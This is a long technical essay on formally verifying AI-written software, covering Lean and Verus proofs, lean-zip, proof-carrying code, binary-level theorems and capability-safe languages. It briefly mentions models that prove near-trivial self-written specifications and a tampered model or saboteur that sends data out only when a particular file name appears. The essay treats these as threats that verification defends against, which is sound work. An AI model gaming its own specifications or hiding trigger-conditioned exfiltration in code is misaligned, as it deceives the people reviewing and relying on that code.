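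Kernel-checked languages are also gaining automation. Lean FRO (2026), the nonprofit that develops Lean, describes a tactic called `grind` that borrows its methods from SMT solvers. It collects known facts, merges terms that it finds to be equal and derives new facts from them. Unlike an SMT solver, `grind` has to produce a proof the kernel can check. Kernel-checked proofs also break when code changes, as the seL4 team learned, but Langley hopes that models will make them easy to repair.

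The clearest advantage of a kernel is that users have less code to trust. A Verus user has to trust the translation into formulas and the solver, both large programs, while a Lean user who wants to know whether a theorem holds has to trust only the kernel. Kernels have faults too, and AI agents found some in Lean's in the summer of 2026. The developers responded by strengthening the official kernel and shipping four others beside it, so that users can check each proof with all five (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

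Claude wrote one of these kernels, con-leche, in Lean under heavy human supervision, and proved it consistent. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts holds in a model built from set theory, so it can never accept a contradiction unless set theory contains one. The official kernel checked this proof, which makes the argument somewhat circular. A fault in Lean's compiler could also undermine con-leche, so it has a Rust translation, con-ron, which is proved to follow the same checking algorithm. A false theorem would now have to get past several independent programs built with different compilers.

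These checks work on proofs that no person could read. When a Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis appeared in November 2026, Andrew Sutherland of MIT had Lean's checker replay all 175,187 modules within hours. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) also reports that two independently written kernels accepted the full proof and that its main theorems use only Lean's three standard axioms.

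### One data structure in Verus and Lean

For *Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean*, Crichton (2026) wrote the same small component, a bitset, in both languages. He wrote most of the specifications by hand and left most of the proofs to AI. A bitset stores a set of numbers below some limit $d$ by using one bit for each possible number. The bits sit in 64-bit words, so the number 70 corresponds to bit 6 of word 1 ($70 = 1 \times 64 + 6$).

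There must always be enough words for all $d$ numbers, and the unused bits at the end of the last word must always be zero. If $d$ is 100, for instance, two words provide 128 bits and the last 28 are padding. A stray 1 in the padding could make one set appear not to be a subset of another when it is.

In Lean, Crichton put the number of words into the array's type, `Vector UInt64 (numWords d)`, so an array of the wrong length does not compile. The bitset also has a field for a proof that the padding condition holds, and nobody can construct a bitset without supplying that proof. This is a stronger guarantee than the `InsidePath` wrapper gave in Rust, which relied on a private constructor and a correct check inside it.

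Rust's types cannot yet hold a computed length in this way, so in Verus Crichton stated both conditions in a separate function, `wf`, and repeated `requires self.wf()` and `ensures self.wf()` on the methods. Verus has a feature for attaching such a condition to a type once, but it worked badly with methods that change the words in place, so he stopped using it. He also had to annotate the padding condition with a *trigger*, which specifies which values the solver should try.

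With Verus, he did have to account for the fixed size of machine integers. The obvious formula for the number of words is $\lfloor (d + 63)/64 \rfloor$, which works in Lean because natural numbers there have no upper limit. In Rust, adding 63 to a number close to the maximum overflows. Verus rejects code that might overflow, so he divided first and then added one if there was a remainder. Rust's standard library has a function for this calculation, but Verus had no specification for it, and he would have had to write one and ask readers to trust it. The Rust bitset also uses less memory, since the Lean version stores each word as a separate object unless the programmer switches to a specialised array type.

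Looking up a number takes about the same amount of code in Lean and Verus. In Lean, the argument has the type `Fin d`, which contains the numbers below `d`, and `grind` proves that the resulting position lies within the array. In Verus, the method requires the number to be below the limit, and the solver proves that the position is within the array.

The two specifications are about equally hard for a reviewer to read, though Lean's is a little shorter. The choice depends more on the surrounding code. A team with a large Rust program can add Verus to part of it. A team that chooses Lean gets a smaller trusted base but, as the developers of Amazon's Cedar policy language found, has few experienced programmers and libraries to draw on. A third option uses both Rust and Lean. *Maybe we've been thinking about verification backwards* (Lorica, 2026) reports that Microsoft is verifying parts of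 its cryptographic library SymCrypt with Aeneas, a tool that translates Rust code into a form that people and models can reason about in Lean.

### How agents built lean-zip

The zlib library that an AI rewrote in Lean is the best-known test of the whole approach, and it happens to do the work of `decompress`. Kim Morrison of the Lean FRO ran the project, called lean-zip, with Claude and no special tools. De Moura describes four steps:

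1. Claude wrote a readable Lean version of the zlib format. At its core is the DEFLATE algorithm, which replaces repeated passages with references to earlier ones and gives frequent symbols shorter codes.
2. The new version passed the original library's tests. De Moura says this confirmed that the two behave the same, though tests can confirm that only for the inputs they contain.
3. Claude stated the important properties as theorems and proved them.
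4. Claude began a faster version, to be proved equivalent to the readable one.

The main theorem from the third step consists of these parts:

| Lean | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `(data : ByteArray)` | For every sequence of bytes, `data`, |
| `(level : UInt8)` | and every compression level, a number from 0 to 255, |
| `(hsize : data.size < 1024 * 1024 * 1024)` | given a proof, `hsize`, that the data is shorter than $2^{30}$ bytes, |
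| `ZlibEncode.compress data level` | compressing the data at that level |
| `ZlibDecode.decompressSingle (...)` | and decompressing the result |
| `= .ok data` | succeeds and returns exactly the original data. |

Read as a program, the theorem is a function that takes `data`, `level` and `hsize` and returns a proof of the equation. Decompression can return an error, but the `.ok` in the equation rules this out.

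The one-gibibyte size limit comes from the proof, not from the zlib format. Lean requires evidence that every function ends, and a common way to provide it is to give a loop "fuel", a counter that goes down with each step and stops the loop at zero. The proof must then show that the fuel never runs out too early. Claude chose a limit sufficient for this, and de Moura expects that a human engineer would have removed it. Larger files may well decompress correctly, but the theorem does not cover them. The website's owner could refuse them.

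Agents have since kept changing the code to make it faster, and Lean rechecks the proof after each change. In a benchmark that Lorica cites, a Rust implementation took 5.77 seconds to compress a 212 MB collection of files, and lean-zip took 4.57. Some other libraries beat both, and lean-zip used more memory. Nobody had to judge whether each change was safe, but the benchmark was still needed to measure whether it was faster.

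Some projects now let agents write code that hardly anyone would want to review. In *FizzBuzz at the Frontier*, Gopinathan (2026) describes a children's counting game that an agent wrote in 1,053 lines of assembly, a notation close to raw machine instructions. A single Lean theorem covers every byte the program prints. Verified Garbage (2026), an experimental library written by language models, applies the same approach to cryptographic algorithms on six families of processor. Its proofs show that the assembly computes what the Lean specifications require and that its running time does not depend on secret keys. Tests seldom detect when running time leaks information about a key, since the output is correct either way.

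### A proved core in a thin shell

Lean and Rocq work best with *pure* functions, which compute a result from their arguments and do nothing else. Useful programs also have to read files, allocate memory and use the network. Many projects therefore put as much code as possible into a pure core with proofs and leave the rest in a thin, unproved shell.

A good example is Fang and Xiong's simulator of a processor with the 47 basic instructions of RISC-V, an open processor design. One agent turned the official manual into a plan that separated pure calculations from everything else. A second wrote the functions in Rocq, and a third wrote the theorems and proofs. When Rocq rejected something, the agent responsible got the error message and the proof state, and tried again.

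One instruction, JALR, jumps to a new address in the program and stores the address to return to. The agents' plan for it included three properties: the return address is correct, the new address is correct, and the last bit of the new address is always zero. A further property, the *frame condition*, requires that memory and all other registers stay unchanged. Without it, an instruction could jump correctly, corrupt an unrelated register and still satisfy its specification.

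The finished core had 1,859 lines of Rocq, of which 922 were theorems and proofs. An extraction tool discarded the proofs and translated the functions into 2,848 lines of C++. The shell, which handles input and output, was 88 lines. The program passed 265 tests and did not crash during 12 hours of testing with 98.2 million generated inputs.

The guarantee has gaps, which Fang and Xiong mostly acknowledge. They assume that the extraction tool is correct. In Rocq the functions work on integers of any size, but the C++ version uses 64-bit integers, so the translation is faithful only if every intermediate value fits in 64 bits. No person checked the theorems against the manual, and the same model wrote the tests, so a misreading of the manual could appear in the code, the theorem and the test.

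How much of a program fits into the core depends on what the program does. A processor simulator is nearly all calculation. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a complete blogging website in Lean, with a server and database. Only a few of the site's properties have proofs, and the rest of the site is ordinary code that its author tested.

### From an agreed intention to a receipt

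If people read only the specification, someone has to write one that the software's users would recognise as what they want. GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026) is a prototype, made with Microsoft Research, for teams without training in formal methods. Before the coding agent writes anything, an AI system reads the project's existing code, asks the team the questions a careful reviewer would ask, and records the answers in a document called the intent artifact. Two reviewers must approve it.

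An entry might be "Only admin accounts get admin tokens", where a token is the digital pass that a user receives after logging in. The system translates whatever it can into Verus. This entry could become

```
ensures token.is_admin() ==> account.is_admin()
```

which means that if the function issues an administrator's token, the account belongs to an administrator. Some requirements resist proof, such as those on a user interface or on a cryptography library from another company, and these become informal specifications that the system checks with tests.

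A coding agent then writes the new code, and Verus checks the proofs. Another model looks for gaps between the intent and what the proofs and tests cover, and sends any it finds back to the coding agent. If two requirements contradict each other, the question goes back to the team. The team receives the code with a receipt listing whether each result rests on a proof or on tests.

Asking the coding model to write its own specification would be simpler, but GitHub Next found that models then tend to prove statements that almost any program would satisfy. Having reviewers approve the specification in English is meant to prevent this, but it depends heavily on an accurate translation from English into Verus.

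There is little evidence so far on how well the procedure works. Le Fil IA's *Vérification formelle d'applications web full-stack écrites par des agents, avec PDD Kit* (2026), an AI-written summary of Microsoft's announcement, mentions a trial on the login code of a demonstration shop, in which the proofs exposed existing bugs and the developer reviewed only the intent. The result is encouraging, but login rules are short and easy to state.

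### The archive program with proofs

The theorem in lean-zip covers most of the owner's second requirement, that the unpacker restore exactly what the user packed. If lean-zip compressed a file under the size limit, no reviewer has to read `decompress` to know that it restores the file exactly. Claude also proved the corresponding theorem for the form of DEFLATE used in ordinary .zip files, which has no zlib wrapping. To cover archives made by other programs, someone would have to write a specification of the DEFLATE format and prove that `decompress` follows it.

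These theorems concern the contents of each file. The module that reads the archive's list of entries and writes files to disk has no theorems at all, as Gopinathan points out in *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, and one of the bugs he later found was there. So the third requirement, that the program write only inside the folder, is still open. A suitable theorem would be a frame condition like the one for JALR. Let $s$ be the state of the disk, $a$ an archive, $f$ the folder and $q$ any path:

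$$\forall s, a, q:\; \neg\,\text{inside}(q, f, s) \;\Rightarrow\; \text{read}(\text{unpack}(s, f, a),\, q) = \text{read}(s, q)$$

The theorem means that, whatever the archive contains, unpacking leaves every file outside the folder unchanged. With the Rust wrapper, a reviewer had to search the program for code that bypassed `InsidePath`. No search is needed here because the theorem covers all of `unpack`. The reviewer has to read the definition of `inside`, which depends on $s$ because a link on the disk can lead out of the folder.

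The proof would also need a model of how the disk behaves, and the model could be wrong. The formula assumes that nothing else changes the disk while `unpack` runs. In the *lean-zip* README, Morrison lists a known limitation where this assumption can fail. After the program creates a folder and before it writes files into it, an attacker with access to the same machine could replace the folder with a link. The fix requires operating-system functions that Lean's standard library did not offer.

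The fourth requirement, that the program read and send nothing else, may not need a proof, depending on how the language treats effects. In Lean, any function that opens a file or a network connection has `IO` in its type. If `decompress` has the type `ByteArray → Except String ByteArray`, a reviewer can see from that one line that it takes bytes, returns bytes or an error message, and cannot read files or send data. The exception is a function implemented in C, because Lean does not check the declared type against the C code. Verus does not mark effects in this way, so a `decompress` that met its postcondition could also send the data elsewhere, provided someone had supplied a specification for the networking function it called.

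Lean's types help much less with the code that writes the files. That code needs `IO`, which permits everything from creating a folder to uploading the password file. Unless the author adds a model of the network and a theorem about it, someone has to read this code line by line. That is manageable if it is as short as the 88 lines around the processor simulator.

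## The case for proofs attached to the compiled program

A proof in Lean or Verus is usually about source code, so the compiled program can still violate what was proved if there is a bug in the compiler or in the runtime, the support code that a language adds to its programs. Gopinathan found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime while testing lean-zip.

Some researchers therefore want the proof to be about the *binary*, the file of machine instructions that runs. The receiver states a policy, the producer supplies the binary with a proof that it obeys the policy, and a small checker accepts or rejects the proof. The source language then need not matter, and the receiver does not have to trust the code's origin, whether that is an AI, a stranger or a decades-old C library.

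### How proof-carrying code works

Necula and Lee proposed this design in 1996 in *Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* and called it proof-carrying code. It addressed a practical problem with packet filters, small programs that select which network packets another program receives. A filter runs fastest inside the operating-system kernel, but code there can read or destroy anything in the computer's memory. Systems of the time guarded against this by interpreting filters, which was slow, or by adding a check before each memory access. Necula and Lee wanted to run plain machine code from an untrusted source at full speed.

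The receiver first publishes a safety policy. A simple one for packet filters might work like this. When the filter starts, register `r1` (a register is a storage slot inside the processor) holds the packet's address and `r2` holds its length $n$, which is at least 64 bytes. The filter may read the byte at position $i$ of the packet only if $0 \le i < n$, and it may not write to memory. It leaves its answer in `r0`, where zero means "discard".

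Suppose that byte 14 of each packet gives the position of another byte, which decides whether the packet is wanted. The producer writes this filter:

```
1  r3 = load(r1 + 14)      read byte 14
2  if r3 >= r2 go to 5     is that position past the end?
3  r0 = load(r1 + r3)      read the byte at that position
4  return
5  r0 = 0                  discard the packet
6  return
```

The sender chooses byte 14 of the packet, just as the creator of an archive chooses the lengths in it. Without line 2, a malicious sender could make the filter read memory past the end of the packet.

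A program called a verification-condition generator now goes through the instructions and collects what must be true for each of them to obey the policy. Line 1 requires $14 < n$. If $v$ is the byte that line 1 read, line 3 requires $v < n$, but the filter reaches line 3 only when the test in line 2 has already found that $v < n$. The generator combines these into a single formula, the verification condition:

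$$\forall n, v:\; (n \ge 64 \,\wedge\, 0 \le v \le 255) \;\Rightarrow\; \big(14 < n \;\wedge\; (v < n \Rightarrow v < n)\big)$$

The producer proves the formula and attaches the proof to the binary. The proof here is short because $14 < 64 \le n$ gives the first part, and the second part is true of any statement. The receiver generates the formula again from the code it received and checks that the attached proof establishes it, much as Lean's kernel checks a proof.

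If the producer leaves out line 2, the condition contains $v < n$ on its own, which is false when $n$ is 64 and $v$ is 200, so no proof exists. Tampering with a finished package nearly always makes the proof fail, and if the altered code and the proof still match, the altered code is safe. The receiver therefore needs no signature and no information about who wrote the filter.

The generator cannot follow a loop forever, so the producer adds an *invariant*, a statement that holds at the start of each pass through the loop. The producer then proves that one pass preserves the invariant.

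Necula and Lee wrote several filters by hand in assembly for the Alpha processor. With their proofs, the filters took up between a few hundred bytes and about a kilobyte. Checking a proof took 1 to 3 milliseconds, once, and the filter then ran without any further checks. Finding a proof took far longer. Lee (1996) puts it at 5 to 10 seconds per filter when the automatic prover needed no help, and sometimes a programmer had to teach the prover a new fact about arithmetic. Checking was thus thousands of times cheaper than finding, which is the difference that lets a weaker checker judge a stronger author. (Linux now accepts similar filters without attached proofs, because its eBPF checker analyses the code itself.)

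### Typed assembly and a smaller trusted base

Few programmers in the 1990s could have written such proofs for a large program, so researchers made compilers produce the evidence. In typed assembly language, which Greg Morrisett, David Walker, Karl Crary and Neal Glew introduced in 1998, the compiler carries the types of the source program all the way down to the machine code. Every place that the code can jump to has a type, which lists what the registers must hold on arrival:

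```
copy: { r1: pointer to bytes, r2: integer, r3: return address }
```

The checker reads the instructions one by one and tracks the type of the value in each register. It rejects a jump to `copy` when `r1` holds an integer, and any instruction inside `copy` that uses `r2` as an address. The types serve as a proof, and a compiler can generate them for programs of any size. But the policy can include only what the types can express, mainly memory safety and jumps to legitimate places.

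In both designs the receiver has to trust a lot. If the verification-condition generator omits a condition, or one of the typing rules is unsound, a dangerous program can pass with a valid proof. Christopher League and colleagues found such an error in the rules of Special J, a Java compiler that attached proofs to its output.

In 2001 Andrew Appel of Princeton proposed *foundational* proof-carrying code, which takes the generator and the typing rules out of the trusted base. The receiver trusts only a logic, a description of what each machine instruction does, and a definition of safety. Let $s \to s'$ mean that the processor can go from state $s$ to state $s'$ in one step that the policy permits, and let $\to^{*}$ mean any number of such steps. Then:

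$$\text{safe}(s) \;\equiv\; \forall s':\; s \to^{*} s' \;\Rightarrow\; \exists s'':\; s' \to s''$$

A program is stuck when it has no permitted next step, for example when it is about to read forbidden memory. It is safe if it never gets stuck. Returning to the caller at the end counts as a step. This resembles the progress property of a sound type system, but applies to the processor. The producer may still use types, but has to define them within the logic and prove each typing rule as a lemma, so an unsound rule does no harm because it can't be proved.

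This makes the proofs longer and the trusted base smaller. By 2003 Appel and his colleagues had a trusted base of less than 2,700 lines, about a tenth of what other such systems needed. Wildmoser, Nipkow, Klein and Nanz reached a similar goal by keeping the verification-condition generator but proving it sound in the proof assistant Isabelle. They tried it on a simple assembly language with a policy against arithmetic overflow.

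Appel's tradeoff suits machine authors better than human ones. Long proofs were a serious burden when experts had to build the tools that wrote them, but a language model needs only computing time to write them.

### Fuzz tests turned into theorems

The largest trial of proofs about compiled code came in October 2026. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, in a collaboration with the company Theorem, proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries without anyone rewriting the libraries in a new language.

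The project avoided much of the usual work of writing specifications by starting from tests that already existed. Google's OSS-Fuzz service continuously *fuzzes* open-source software, which means that it runs the software on enormous numbers of generated inputs and watches for crashes. For each library, someone has written one or more entry points, small functions that pass arbitrary bytes to the library. An entry point for the archive program might look like this:

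```
int test(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    decompress(data, size);
    return 0;
}
```

A fuzzer calls `test` with one input after another. The corresponding theorem covers all inputs at once:

$$\forall d:\; \text{size}(d) < 64\ \text{MB} \;\Rightarrow\; \text{run}(\text{binary}, d)\ \text{exits normally}$$

There are more than $2^{500{,}000{,}000}$ such inputs, so fuzzing could never try a noticeable fraction of them. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), exiting normally means exiting without a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion (a condition the programmer wrote into the code, which stops the program if it is false). Memory-safety errors need to be listed separately from crashes because a processor does not track where one array ends and the next begins. A program can therefore read a few bytes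 too far without crashing, and a policy that forbade only crashes would allow it.

OpenNET, a Russian technology news site, reports in *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026) that Claude's proofs total about 180 million lines of Rocq, with about 600,000 lines for a binary of 18,000 instructions. That is about 33 lines of proof per instruction. The seL4 proof has 23 lines for each line of C, which usually becomes several instructions, and it shows that the code meets a full specification. Claude's proofs are therefore much longer relative to the code, even though they prove a much weaker property.

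Working at the machine level probably explains a good part of this. A binary has no variables or arrays, just registers and one long row of numbered bytes. Each time an instruction writes to memory, the proof has to show that the write doesn't change any other byte that later steps depend on. In C or Rust, the structure of the program makes many of those facts obvious.

Trying to prove a false theorem about a program can also reveal bugs, because the proof breaks down at the input that causes the failure. OpenNET reports that Claude found hundreds of errors that fuzzing had missed and prepared fixes for them. One was a buffer overflow in libexpat, a widely used library for reading XML files. Anthropic notes that some of the bugs had gone undetected for years. The maintainers of these libraries may find the fixes as useful as the theorems.

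The theorems apply to a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, and the model leaves out concurrent programs, libraries loaded at startup, and hardware faults. Because the specifications are fuzz tests, a function that no test reaches has no theorem, and the 123 libraries have 239 entry points, or about two each. Each theorem also covers only the way its fuzz test calls the library. Another program that calls the same functions in a different order, or with arguments the test never passes, gets no guarantee unless someone proves a theorem about that program too.

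### Proofs for the processors in use

Most servers have x86 or ARM processors, and few have RISC-V. Most Linux programs also use glibc, a large standard library for C, while the Anthropic project used a much smaller one called musl. *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) describes an attempt to bring verification closer to ordinary computers. The security companies Zellic and V12 began the project, which uses Lean, in mid-September 2026 and published the first results at the end of October.

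The function `strcmp`, which compares two pieces of text, shows the difference in difficulty. In musl, compiled for RISC-V, it has 14 instructions and 4 jumps. The version glibc uses on a recent x86 processor has 316 instructions, including some that handle many bytes at once, and 45 jumps. A program that uses glibc cannot avoid this code, since glibc calls `strcmp` while starting up. By the time a simple C program reaches `main`, the first function its author wrote, the x86 build has typically executed about ten times as many distinct instructions as the RISC-V build.

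Leip presents a theorem that covers a complete run of one program, from the moment Linux loads it to the moment it exits, including memory allocation, input and output. Every run that reaches `main` ends in a specified way. A run may crash during start-up, but the theorem still limits what the program can have printed.

Zellic's result also depends on many assumptions. The processor must match the one in the developers' test machine, Linux must never refuse a request for memory, and nothing outside the program may interfere with it. As in the Anthropic project, the program does one thing at a time and contains its own copy of the standard library. Anthropic's result is far broader and Zellic's applies to a more realistic machine, but neither yet covers a typical server program as people install it.

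Leip argues that the extra work is justified because proofs about binaries rule out compiler errors and cover the output of any compiler, as well as machine code written by hand. He also argues that the trusted base is smaller, because a complete description of a processor is simpler than a complete description of a programming language. The processor description has to be written only once, since every later proof can use it.

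Even a compiler that works as intended can remove a safety check. A C compiler may assume that undefined behaviour, such as signed integer overflow, never happens. If a programmer tests for overflow by letting it happen and looking at the result, the compiler can treat the test as always false and delete it. Someone reading the source code will then see a check that the binary lacks. A verified compiler such as CompCert avoids translation errors, but it doesn't help with a binary that another compiler produced.

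### Theorems about purpose

Like type soundness, absence of crashes is a weak property. An unpacker could send a copy of every upload to a stranger without ever crashing. A proof that a program never crashes rules out one large class of security flaws, but it does not show that the program does its job.

This is a limit of the theorems that people have chosen so far, and proofs about binaries can cover much more. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues at Google DeepMind and Google (2026) verified the reference implementation of Signal, a protocol for encrypted messages. They worked on unmodified code compiled for ARM processors. They proved the properties that people use Signal for, such as forward secrecy and post-compromise security. Forward secrecy means that someone who steals a user's current keys still cannot read earlier messages. Post-compromise security means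 that a conversation can become secure again after such a theft.

One agent wrote the specifications in Lean under human guidance, and a team of other agents searched for proofs without help. Lean's kernel checked each proof against the approved specification, so a prover could not succeed by proving something easier. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of proof.

All of this depends on about 26,000 lines of specifications and processor descriptions, which somebody has to get right. That is 250 times shorter than the proofs, but it still takes a long time to review and is much longer than the trusted base that Appel's group needed for its simpler policy. A more ambitious theorem requires people to trust more, even if the checker stays small. Much of the processor description can be reused for other programs, but the definitions of Signal's secrecy properties are of little use for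 an archive program.

If the binary has a proof, the source code may not be needed at all. An engineer writing for zkSecurity has Claude Code write RISC-V assembly and prove it correct in Lean, without using Rust or C. The programs run inside zkVMs, systems that produce cryptographic evidence of a computation while revealing little about it. When such a program fails, an outsider sees mostly meaningless numbers and may never find out why, so ruling out bugs beforehand is especially important. The idea goes back to a 2013 paper on writing assembly inside a proof assistant, but the engineer had been put off by the labour of writing the proofs. Verified Garbage similarly argues that cryptographic assembly can be as intricate as speed requires, because the proof guarantees the result.

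Without readable source, however, people cannot easily check what a program does in the cases its specification left out. A proof about a binary also applies only to that exact binary. Recompiling the same source with a newer compiler can change thousands of instructions, and a person or model then has to repair the proof. Source-level proofs need no change. For software that people will have to maintain, it seems better to keep both readable source and a proof about the binary that runs.

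### Whether safer source code shortens the proof

The source language need not affect what the checker accepts, but it may affect how hard the proof is to find. Compilers normally discard types, so a value in a binary has a known size but no known type, and whoever writes the proof has to reconstruct what the programmer knew. A compiler for a safe language could keep the type information in its output, as compilers that target typed assembly language do.

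The most striking evidence dates from 2001, when George Necula and Shree Rahul showed that for machine code compiled from Java, the producer could replace the proof of type safety with a series of hints that guide the checker. The hints averaged 12% of the size of the code, far less than 33 lines of proof for each instruction.

But the two figures measure different things. Java checks at run time whether a position lies inside an array, and stops with an error if it doesn't, so the proof only has to show that the check is present. A no-crash theorem has to show that the check never fails. Necula and Rahul's checker also assumed that Java's typing rules were sound, whereas a foundational proof would derive everything from the processor's behaviour.

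Rust supplies some newer, indirect evidence. The Rust Foundation describes a tool that generated thousands of proof harnesses for the standard library. The tool works on an intermediate form of the program that the compiler produces before machine code and that still has Rust's types. It uses those types to determine what arguments each function takes, then calls the function with symbolic inputs, placeholders that stand for every possible value. Nobody has to change the source. But these proofs do not cover the machine code, so the compiler remains in the trusted base, and the project did not compare Rust with C.

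A proper test would give one model the same library in C and in Rust and compare its proofs about the two binaries. The Rust proof would probably be shorter, because Rust's borrowing rules settle in advance which parts of memory can overlap, and overlap is a large part of what makes proofs about machine code difficult. The reduction would be smaller than the Java figure suggests, because a fuzz test counts a Rust panic as a crash, so the proof would still have to show that every list access is in range. The choice of language would matter more for the parts that nobody manages to prove, where a mistake in Rust usually stops the program and a mistake in C may let an attacker take control of it.

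### The archive program as a binary

A proof of this kind could show the website's owner that the program meets the first requirement, that it never crash or corrupt memory. The proof would work even if `decompress` belongs to an old C library, which Rust's guarantees don't cover. The owner would not have to read the library or trust the compiler that built it.

Whoever runs the website then has to meet the theorem's conditions. If the theorem covers inputs under 64 MB, the server has to refuse larger archives. The server also has to run the same binary that the theorem describes, on a processor that the model describes. Zellic's assumption that Linux never refuses a request for memory would be a weakness here. DEFLATE can shrink very repetitive data about a thousandfold, so a malicious 64 MB archive could expand to about 64 GB and exhaust the server's memory. The program would need its own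 limit on output, and the proof would have to include that limit.

The second requirement, exact restoration, needs a theorem about what `decompress` returns. OpenNET reports that Claude also proved that the zlib code in the Linux kernel conforms to the published standard for the format. lean-zip still lacks a theorem of this kind.

The other two requirements need a policy about the program's contact with the outside world. Here the binary has an advantage over source code, because a program can open a file or a network connection only by making a *system call*, a request to the operating system. The policy can ignore how the program works inside and restrict these requests. For the unpacker running on archive $a$ with folder $f$:

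$$\forall a,\; \forall c \in \text{calls}(\text{unpack}, a, f):\; \text{allowed}(c, f)$$

The owner would have to read the definition of `allowed`, which might permit only these requests:

- reading the uploaded archive
- creating folders and writing files, through calls that refuse any path leading out of $f$
- asking for memory
- exiting

Anything else would break the policy, including every network connection and every attempt to read another file. To open files, the program could use the Linux call `openat2`, which can reject any path that leaves a given folder, whether through `..` or a link. Linux checks the path as it opens the file, so an attacker can't get around the check by swapping a folder for a link just beforehand. Morrison listed vulnerability to this swap as a weakness of lean-zip. Because the theorem covers every archive, it would also rule out code that sends files away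 only when one particular name appears.

Theorems of this kind are feasible, since Zellic's theorem already limits what a program may print. The evidence can also take forms other than proof. *Agora* (Chen, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) describes a service in which untrusted parties analyse a binary and submit claims about it, and small trusted validators check the claims against a policy.

An owner who wants only the last two requirements may find it easier to have the operating system enforce much the same list while the program runs, and stop the program when it makes a forbidden request. A proof also assures the owner that no upload will ever cause such a stop. That assurance is unlikely to justify hundreds of thousands of lines of Rocq for a website that unpacks holiday photos, but it could for software that must not stop halfway, such as the controller of a medical device.

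## The case for capability-safe languages

A function with no way to reach the network cannot send anyone's files over it, whether its author is careless, malicious or a language model that an attacker has tampered with. Supporters of capability-safe languages want reviewers to be able to learn the worst that code could do by reading a few lines, before they ask whether it is correct.

In most languages, a reviewer can learn little from those lines, because any function can open any file or network connection. This is called *ambient authority*, which is access that code has without being given it. A theorem about the binary's system calls can rule out misuse of this authority, but the proof is very long. Capability-safe languages have no ambient authority, so a function can use only what other code gives it.

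### References that carry permission

Jack Dennis and Earl Van Horn proposed capabilities in 1966, for computers that several programs share. A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and grants the right to use it. In most systems, a program presents only a name, such as a file path, and the operating system checks separately whether that program may use the resource.

The malicious archive exploits this separation. Its creator has no right to change the website's login page, but the unpacker does, and it applies its own rights to whatever name the archive contains. Security researchers call such a program a confused deputy. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) credits Dennis and Van Horn with removing the problem by tying the name to the permission. If the unpacker can write only through a folder object that its caller passed in, the name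 `../../site/login.php` doesn't give it access to the login page.

Miller (2006), in *Robust Composition*, developed the idea for programming languages. His starting point was that separately written programs, once combined, may damage each other in ways nobody foresaw. In his model the capabilities are ordinary references to objects, and code can come to hold a reference in only four ways:

- It had the reference when the program started.
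- It created the object itself.
- Its own creator gave it the reference.
- Other code that already had the reference passed it on.

A reviewer can therefore work out the most a function could affect by following references, without knowing what the function does with them.

Code can also narrow a permission before passing it on:

```
site    = disk.folder("/srv/site")
uploads = site.folder("uploads/ana")
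unpack(archive, createOnly(uploads))
```

Here `createOnly` returns an object whose only method creates a new file in `uploads`. The object keeps its reference to `uploads` private, so `unpack` cannot use the object to read or delete existing files, and `uploads` provides no way to reach `site` above it. To make the permission revocable, the caller could add a switch that makes the object refuse all further requests.

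Critics long held that capability systems cannot do this. *Capability Myths Demolished*, by Miller, Yee and Shapiro, lists that claim among three common misconceptions, along with the belief that such systems cannot confine a program. *Paradigm Regained*, by Miller and Shapiro, explains that the supposed proofs went wrong because they considered only which program holds a reference to which object, and ignored objects like `createOnly` that enforce their own rules.

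### What a language has to leave out

The guarantee fails if code can reach a resource by any other route, so a capability-safe language has to close several routes that programmers are used to. With global mutable state, one part of the program could store `site` in a shared variable and `decompress` could read it. With unrestricted imports, `decompress` could load the networking library. Reflection, which lets a running program look up its own parts by name, is just as dangerous. *How Capabilities Work in Austral* points out that Python code can find a class by name and create an instance anywhere, and that C code can in principle cast anything to anything. A C program can forge a reference from a number, so capability safety depends on memory safety.

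E, a language that Miller and others began in the late 1990s, was built around these rules but never had many users. Its object references are its capabilities, so programmers have no separate permission system to learn. According to *Two E language implementations*, its syntax is also meant to make security audits easy.

Joe-E is a subset of Java designed for writing programs with strong security properties that a reviewer can check (Mettler, Wagner and Close, 2010). A tool rejects Java code that uses a source of ambient authority. The code it accepts is still valid Java with the same meaning, so programmers can use existing compilers and most of their Java experience.

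Austral, a more recent language, enforces the rules with *linear types*. A linear value must be used exactly once, which prevents code from copying it. When an Austral program starts, it receives a root capability, from which it derives all others. Austral's tutorial presents this as a defence against supply-chain attacks, in which an update makes a widely trusted library malicious. If a program never gave the library a network capability, the new version cannot start sending data until someone changes the program to supply one. This protection matters more when agents choose the libraries, because people may not have reviewed them.

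### Permissions the compiler can track

In E, a reviewer has to trace the references by hand. Scala 3 has an experimental feature, *capture checking*, that makes the compiler trace them by recording in each value's type which capabilities the value holds. The type `Bytes -> Bytes` describes a *pure* function, which holds no capabilities. A function of type `Bytes ->{net} Bytes` may use the capability `net`.

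Suppose that the archive program accepts its decompression function as an argument:

```
def unpack(archive: Archive, folder: Folder^,
           decompress: Bytes -> Bytes): Unit
```

The `^` marks `folder` as a capability for the compiler to track. This function is acceptable as the third argument:

```
d => inflate(d)
```

The compiler rejects this one:

```
d => { net.send(d); inflate(d) }
```

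A function from `Bytes` to `Bytes` that uses `net` has the type `Bytes ->{net} Bytes`, so the compiler does not accept it as an argument to `unpack`, which requires a pure function. A saboteur cannot avoid this by sending data only when a particular file name appears, because the compiler checks whether the function can ever use `net`. The type is also more informative than Lean's `IO`, which does not distinguish one effect from another.

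Capture checking can also limit how long code keeps a permission. In an example from *LACUNA* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a program lends a file-reading capability called `io` to a block of code. The compiler accepts a block that reads a file and returns the text. It rejects a block that returns the function `(p: String) => readFile(io, p)`, with the message that `io` "outlives its scope". Whoever received that function could keep reading files after the loan ended.

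### Agents that act by writing Scala

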